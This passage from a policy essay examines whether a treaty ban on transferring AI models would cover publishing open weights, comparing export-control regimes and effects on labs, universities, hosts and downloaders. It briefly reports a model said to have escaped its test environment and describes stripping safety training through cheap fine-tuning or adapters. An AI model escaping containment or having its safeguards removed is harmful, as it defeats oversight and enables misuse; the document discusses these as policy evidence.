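Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, the places in a supply chain where a government can block access. MacCarthy suggests targeting the platforms that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and the companies that rent out servers to run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most people use one or the other, and American law can reach all of these companies. MacCarthy accepts that it cannot easily reach foreign platforms and data centres, and proposes cooperation with China to close that gap.

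Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit for that computing power as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

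That is enough to hinder training a large model, but not using a published one. Kimi K3 runs on 16 chips of about that speed, so a data centre could run about 47 copies of it for a Chinese company before reaching the limit. Controls at this point can slow down the next open model from a country under embargo, but they would do little to stop a government or company from using a model that is already online.

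### China's draft controls

China has more to lose from strict controls on publication, because its companies make most of the leading open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include these models. Some observers thought President Xi had ruled this out when he called that month for open source to be encouraged. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech. Chinese policy regularly requires both development and security, and Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

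China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Exports of open-source technology would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

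If a developer needs a licence, even a simple one, to release a restricted model as open source, then the exemption covers only what people do with the file after the first upload. China would treat the original publication as an export that the government may refuse, the reverse of the American rule. The draft may change before it becomes final, and it has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the ministry announced the draft.

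| Control | Material already public | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| NSG guidelines | Exempt | Unclear |
| US general rule (§ 734.7) | Exempt | Exempt |
| US encryption rules, 1996–2000 | Electronic code stays under control | Licence needed for electronic code |
| US encryption rules since 2000 | Free to share | No licence, but notice to the government (since 2021 only for non-standard cryptography) |
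| US rule on gun files, 2020 | Stays under control if ready for a machine | Licence needed if ready for a machine |
| US rule on model weights, 2025 (never enforced) | Exempt | Exempt |
| China's draft, 2026 | Exempt | Apparently a simplified licence |

### What the exemptions imply about "transfer"

Governments would not need to exempt published technology if publishing it could never be an export or a transfer, so the exemptions suggest that it can be. Several of these rules fit that explanation. The EU counts making a file available electronically as an export and exempts the public domain separately. The State Department treated the upload of the gun files as a possible export, and China's draft apparently treats open-source releases the same way.

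The general American rule fits less well, because it takes published technology out of the regulations altogether rather than treating publication as an export that needs no licence. Officials therefore never have to decide whether an upload is an export. When Commerce wanted to control encryption on websites, it wrote a special definition of "export", perhaps because the ordinary meaning did not clearly cover uploads. A publisher could fairly cite this as a sign that lawyers have doubted whether an upload is an export.

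If governments exempt published information because controlling it is futile, that reason covers copies of a file that is already online but not the first upload, which a government can still prevent. If the reason is freedom of expression, it also covers the first upload. The Harvard Law Review essay describes § 734.7 in broadly this way, as a rule that protects free access to information. On that view, governments exempt publication because they value it, whether or not it transfers anything. A further, practical reason is that licensing officials assess a named buyer and a stated use, and a public release has neither.

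None of these reasons depends on the meaning of "transfer". The exemptions are therefore good evidence that governments often choose to tolerate publication, but only weak evidence that they think a ban on transfer does not cover publication.

An exemption for published items also permits less under a licensing system than it would under the sample clause. Most items on a control list can go abroad once the government approves, so exempting the published ones only spares people an application. The sample clause forbids every transfer and lets no official approve one. An exemption for publication would allow anyone in the world to obtain a model that the treaty bars a government from giving even to its closest ally, so a tribunal would want clear wording before it accepted such an exemption.

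Drafters would know that the NSG and Wassenaar definitions, each only a sentence long, offer wording for such an exemption, so leaving it out would count against the publisher. The publisher's best reply would be that governments are so used to the exemption that they took it for granted. The negotiating record might support this if a delegation had said the exemption was assumed and nobody had objected.

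The exemption could also enter through national law. A government that joined the treaty would probably implement it by adding covered models to its existing export-control list. In the United States, § 734.7 would exempt any published model from control unless Commerce wrote another exception like the one for gun files. The treaty would still fully bind the United States, but American companies could publish covered models without breaking American law. Other parties would have little reason to complain if they also applied their own public-domain exemptions to covered models. Their shared practice might then become the accepted reading of the clause, unless some government objected early and kept objecting.

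## What would a ban on publication mean for open-source developers?

Suppose the parties decide that the sample clause has no implied public-domain exemption, and that publishing a covered model's weights counts as transferring the model. Each party then makes it a crime for anyone under its jurisdiction to transfer a covered model. The threshold for coverage is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in both drafts.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend largely on whom the law applies to, because a company that trains models, a website that stores them and a person with a copy on a hard disk do different things with the same file.

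### A laboratory with a new model

A laboratory could still train a covered model, keep it and sell access through a hosted service, but it could not upload the weights. Domestic law would probably punish the upload as an attempted transfer even if nobody had downloaded the file.

The words "any recipient whatsoever" would also block most ways of sharing a model with a few trusted parties, even though the law is aimed at open release. The laboratory could not send a copy to an outside tester, sell one to a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or even send one to a foreign subsidiary that is legally a separate company.

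Below the threshold, the laboratory could publish as before. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, the largest ordinary model under the limit would have

10²⁴ / (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ parameters,

or about 11 billion. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A mixture-of-experts model could be several times larger.

The law's effect on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, is less clear. A laboratory could train a covered model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a small model for publication. The small model's own training might stay under the limit, although much of its ability would come from the large one. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation takes much less computation than training from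 scratch. Laboratories could publish a good part of what the law was meant to keep private unless it also counted the large model's training toward the limit, and that rule might cover a great many small models that nobody considers dangerous.

The main effect on Chinese developers would be lost business. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.AI, as saying it is "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Li's company could still sell a hosted service abroad, but not to customers who refuse to send their data to a Chinese server. A ban would also hurt American developers of open models. Hedlin says some already struggle to raise money because investors think less of a business that gives its weights away.

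### A university that modifies public weights

Now take a university that has a copy of Kimi K3, trains it further on medical texts in Swahili and wants to post the result. People do this sort of thing all the time. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish modified versions of existing ones. (Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. The paper is not the essay of almost the same name on the 2025 American export rule.)

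The university's own training would use a tiny fraction of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would apply to it only if the law also counted the compute Moonshot used to train K3. If the law did not, anyone could train K3 on a handful of examples and lawfully republish it. A workable ban would therefore have to add the two together, and the university could not publish its Swahili model, even though other people would still have copies of K3.

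The European Union has taken the opposite approach in its AI Act. Gomes explains that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. This spares most universities, but also most people who strip out safeguards, because removing safeguards takes very little computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undermine the safety training of one of its closed models with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

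The university might get round the ban by publishing an adapter, a small file that contains only the changes. Developers commonly write the change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million numbers, while two narrow tables, each 8,192 by 16, have a total of about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. Nobody can run the adapter without K3, so publishing it is probably not a transfer of a covered model.

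That would help the university, but an adapter can remove safeguards as easily as it can add support for Swahili. The law would then let people share one of the most dangerous kinds of modification while banning a complete, harmless medical model. Drafters could prohibit adapters meant to remove safeguards, but officials would then have to judge each adapter's purpose.

The ban on transfers would still allow the university to publish papers, test results and most code. Researchers would find it harder to check each other's results, because the university could not send its modified model to another institution, even one in the same city. It could let outside researchers log in and run experiments on its machines. A university that had no copy of K3 when the law took effect would depend on such access.

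### A site that hosts models

Each download is arguably a new transfer, so a hosting site would have to remove every covered model, including those it had offered for years. The original models would be fairly easy to find, since Scher and colleagues counted only 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including some closed models.

Modified versions are a bigger problem. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but altering a single weight changes the hash. Comparing the weights with those of known models would probably catch light fine-tuning but miss heavier changes. A new model's file shows how many parameters it has but not how much text it was trained on, so the site would have to trust the uploader's figure or demand evidence. A check that was wrong once in a thousand times would misjudge about 2,000 of two million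 models.

The government would also have to decide whether a site is liable for every covered file it hosts, or only for those it has been told about. Full liability would probably lead small sites to accept uploads only from companies they know. If sites were liable only after being told about a file, people would have time to copy it before it was removed.

Companies that run open models for paying customers send them answers, never the weights, so a company that already had K3 could keep selling access to it, but a new competitor could not obtain a copy. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, attributes the low price of Chinese models partly to competition among such companies. Any company with servers can offer the models, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI, which pushes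 prices towards the cost of computing. The ban would limit competition over existing models to companies that got a copy in time, and would leave each new covered model with one supplier.

### People who share a copy

The sample clause does not ban possession or use. Someone with a copy of K3 could keep it, run it and move it to another of their own computers. Giving it to a friend or selling a computer with the model still on it would be a transfer.

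A ban on publication could apply to people who use BitTorrent only to download a model, because the software normally sends pieces of a file to other users while it is still downloading the rest. It is uncertain whether those pieces count as a covered model, since no single user may have supplied enough of the file to run. A prosecutor would probably argue that all the users knowingly took part in one transfer.

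Posting a link is also a borderline case, because the person who posts it does not transfer any weights. Most countries punish people who help others commit a crime, and a government might use that rule against people who post links. Courts also generally require some knowledge for a serious offence, and someone who shares a renamed and modified file may not know how much computation went into the original.

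### Downloading under a receipt duty

If the drafters also copied Article II of the NPT, each party would promise not to receive covered models "from any transferor whatsoever". This would matter most when the publisher's State had not joined the treaty. That State could put a covered model online without breaching the treaty, but a member State would be in breach if one of its ministries downloaded the model.

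A State's duty not to receive models would not by itself cover private downloads, because those are not acts of the State. The domestic laws assumed here would have to forbid them as well. People could still use the model through a hosted service and keep any copy they had before the rule took effect, because the duty covers only receiving a model.

A person could rent a server in a country outside the treaty, download the weights onto it, and run the model from home without the file entering their own country. A law written like a customs rule would not cover this. But a court that followed the NPT's history would probably call it receipt, because the person can run the model without anybody's permission, which is what the British delegate meant by an "independent capability".

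The receipt duty would also hinder people who protect others from dangerous models. A government institute that wanted to test an outsider's open model on its own machines would have to receive it first. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack of July 2026, and Uren quotes the company as saying that this took hours instead of the usual days. An American company without a copy could not have done the same under a receipt duty that covered GLM-5.2. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets States keep small amounts of the agents they must defend against, and an AI treaty would need a similar exception.

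### Misuse and permanence

Hardly anyone in the 2026 debate proposes a ban on all open models. MacCarthy, who makes one of the clearest cases for restriction, calls such a ban "a terrible idea" and instead wants governments to test models before release and outlaw the ones that fail.

MacCarthy's evidence of danger is uneven. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's system. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer was correct or that a beginner could have followed it.

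People often object that a ban would bind only the law-abiding. MacCarthy replies that the same is true of gun and copyright laws, which still make what they ban harder to find and unattractive to ordinary companies. The comparison with guns overstates how well a ban would work, because a single leaked file, unlike a smuggled gun, can supply everyone. The comparison works better for the largest models, because few people can run them without a commercial data centre, where the law can be enforced.

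*Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (2026), a personal essay, cites the NPT as a precedent, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group, whose members control exports of chemical and biological materials. These precedents support licensing at least as well as they support a ban. The Australia Group's lists include chemicals with ordinary industrial uses, and governments allow most sales of them after checking the buyer.

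Amodei's primary concern in the Anthropic statement is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a danger that Amodei thinks does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The second concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei worries that biology will favour attackers, because a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas a defence takes years to produce even in the best case. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies dated 24 July, makes the opposite argument about cyberattacks, that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Both arguments can be right, because a company can sometimes repair faulty software in a day, while vaccinating a population takes much longer. A threshold based on computation is a poor way to act on either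 argument because it treats cyberattacks and biological attacks alike.

The letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, places more emphasis on the permanence of release and warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

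Scott Alexander would wait to ban open models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that criminals will use them in a damaging attack, and that governments will then panic and ban them before anything much worse happens. Most terrorists who have tried biological weapons have been bad at it, and the median number of deaths in a list of such incidents is zero. But Alexander admits that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so a large disaster may come without a smaller one first as a warning.

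Waiting to ban publication is riskier with a treaty than Alexander's account suggests. A single government can pass an emergency law in weeks, but the NPT took years to negotiate, and every model published during negotiations would stay in circulation. Drafters could reduce this risk by agreeing a text early and letting it take effect only if tests find a specified capability in an open model.

### Who would lose access

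The companies on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two leading American developers of closed models were warning policymakers about open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this could lead to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban. On the other side, the letter's signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, which rents out such chips. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August, including OpenAI.

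The concern about concentrated power holds whatever anyone's motives, because few places have the hardware. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States and China had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The gap in computing power is much wider. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share roughly a tenth. Few of those other countries could train a leading model, so downloading one is their best chance of having one that no foreign company can switch off.

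This argument is weaker against a ban above a threshold than against a general ban. Gomes has in mind mostly smaller versions of open models, adapted to local needs and run on ordinary servers, and many of these would fall below 10²⁴ FLOP. A ministry that could afford the hardware for Kimi K3, or a country whose language the small models handle badly, would lose more.

Open models do not end dependence on foreign suppliers. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will only exchange one dependency for another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models to Huawei's strategy in telephone networks, because Chinese companies can give away the weights and sell everything around them. Still, a hosted model may stop working after a political quarrel, whereas a downloaded one keeps working, so its users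 depend on the supplier for the next version rather than the current one.

Gomes also expects restriction to displace risk, because people who cannot get open models legally will use informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor them. The paper's evidence comes from related areas. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders told the research firm Gartner that they suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These findings show that people evade rules on AI, but not how many would break a law on weights, or whether the evasion would do more harm than the open releases it replaced. Gomes would rather allow wide distribution and build monitoring into the chips, overseen by an international body similar to the IAEA.

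Researchers' more immediate worry is losing access to open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. As the university's case shows, a researcher with full access to a company's interface still cannot see the weights, and the company can change the model halfway through an experiment.

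*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, as it did with open-source software. The comparison only partly holds, because users can install a patch to protect themselves from a software flaw, but an attacker who has a copy of a dangerous model can keep using it after the danger is discovered. Scrutiny still helps governments and defenders learn what they face sooner than they would with a closed model. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and wants tests to settle the question. CFG adds that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

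*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only where the risk is unacceptable and a less burdensome measure would not reduce it. The evidence reviewed here fits that rule better than it fits a general ban. The hard part is deciding who must prove what, because governments that have to prove the danger before restricting a model may not get the proof until after its release.

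The leading American laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In a Manhattan Institute proposal, Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant it to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with an independent risk evaluation before each release. The United States could not adopt this plan for covered models under a strict non-transfer clause, because a government that rewards a company for publishing on schedule is encouraging the release. If the promise is binding, the release starts to look like one the State has ordered.

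### How much room diplomacy leaves

China would lose the most from a ban on publication. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Chinese laboratories have produced the strongest open-weight models since 2025. In July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to take up open-source AI and promised developing countries help with AI. He also welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded in Shanghai the day before. If China supported a ban, it would be asking those countries to give up the open-source AI it had just promoted to them.

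The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that all 21 economies in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including the United States and China, endorsed open-source AI models with "strong security assurance" in a joint statement on 23 July. The statement also called for respect for security, data protection and intellectual property. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said the phrase gives hesitant governments room to test and verify open models before they use them. Although the ministerial statement is not a treaty, a government that signed it would find it awkward to support a ban on publication soon afterwards, but could consistently support testing.

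The United States and China were meanwhile quarrelling over the same models. In the week of the APEC statement, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible (Uren). A treaty that limited only publication would not settle this dispute over copying and competition, because a company can distil a rival's model without publishing the new model's weights.

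Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Washington in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The report does not mention open models. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The change may be only in name, but if the talks are about systems far beyond today's, an agreement might leave current open models unrestricted, as Article I of the MIRI agreement does.

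If a dangerous model appears online, one government could use the incident channel to ask the other to have the files removed. The channel would be more useful if the governments also had to warn each other before a release.

Hedlin suggests that the United States would negotiate better if it had strong open models of its own. The United States and China would then both be limiting something they had, and China would be less likely to see an American proposal as a pretext for "kneecapping China's AI industry". Hedlin wants Washington to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. MacCarthy would instead make access to the American market conditional on passing safety tests.

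Neither China nor the United States is fully committed to openness. China's draft export controls of October appear to require a licence for some open releases, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a potential shift in Beijing's long-held position. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings have left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

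A ban on publishing every covered model is therefore unlikely for now. Testing before release is more likely, because it fits the APEC wording, the direction of China's draft and what Amodei, MacCarthy and the Manhattan Institute each propose. A serious attack using an open model could change this quickly.

### Four ways to word the clause

Like the sample clause, the following wordings are illustrations and are not taken from any draft treaty. One option is to leave the sample clause as it is, with no mention of publication. Governments would then argue over whether publication is a transfer, and developers in countries with more cautious governments would stop publishing first.

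An express ban above the threshold would remove the doubt:

> "Transfer" includes making the weights of a covered model available to the public, whether or not anyone obtains them.

Under a ban on publication, uploading the weights would itself be a breach. The drafters would still have to say how to count the computation used to make modified and distilled models, and whether models already online are exempt.

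A third version would allow release after prior review:

> A Party may permit publication of a covered model's weights if an independent body has tested the model with and without its safeguards and found that publication would not create an unacceptable risk.

The tests have to include the model without its safeguards because some people who download it will remove them. CFG proposes a scheme of this type, in which developers must demonstrate more safety before they publish more capable models. It also notes that no common standard exists for such decisions. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. The clause would need another sentence to allow this, since its current wording permits publication but not private delivery.

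The effect on open-source developers would then depend on what counts as an unacceptable risk. Astral Codex Ten points out that Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If a reviewer failed every model that could help a hacker, the review would soon amount to a ban. If each government reviewed its companies' models by its own standard, the strictest government would gain little, because its citizens could download any model the most lenient government had approved.

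The fourth version is an express exemption:

> This Article does not apply to a developer's publication of its own weights, or to anything done with weights so published.

The words "its own" keep a thief from making a stolen model lawful by posting it. The American control on model weights of January 2025 is a precedent for the exemption. The essay *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security as saying that the benefits of publishing without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Since that balance may change, the parties could usefully let the exemption expire after two years unless they renewed it.

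The table shows how the four illustrations would apply to covered models, assuming that governments enforce them against private persons and that the receipt duty uses the same definitions. None of the four restricts models below the threshold.

| Actor | Silence | Express ban above a threshold | Release after prior review | Express exemption for publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a new model | Probably may not publish | May not upload | May publish if the model passes | May publish |
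| University with a modified version | Probably may not publish; adapters unclear | May not publish if the original training counts; adapters unclear | Needs a new review, unless the rules waive it for small changes | May publish if the original developer did |
| Hosting site | Probably must remove covered models | Must remove them and screen uploads | May host approved models; older ones need their own rule | May host published models, but not leaked ones |
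| Person sharing a copy | Probably may not share, even privately | May not share, even privately | May share an approved model if the approval covers copies | May share a published model, but not a leaked one |
| Downloader under the receipt duty | Probably may not download | May not download | May download approved models | May download published models, even from outside the treaty |
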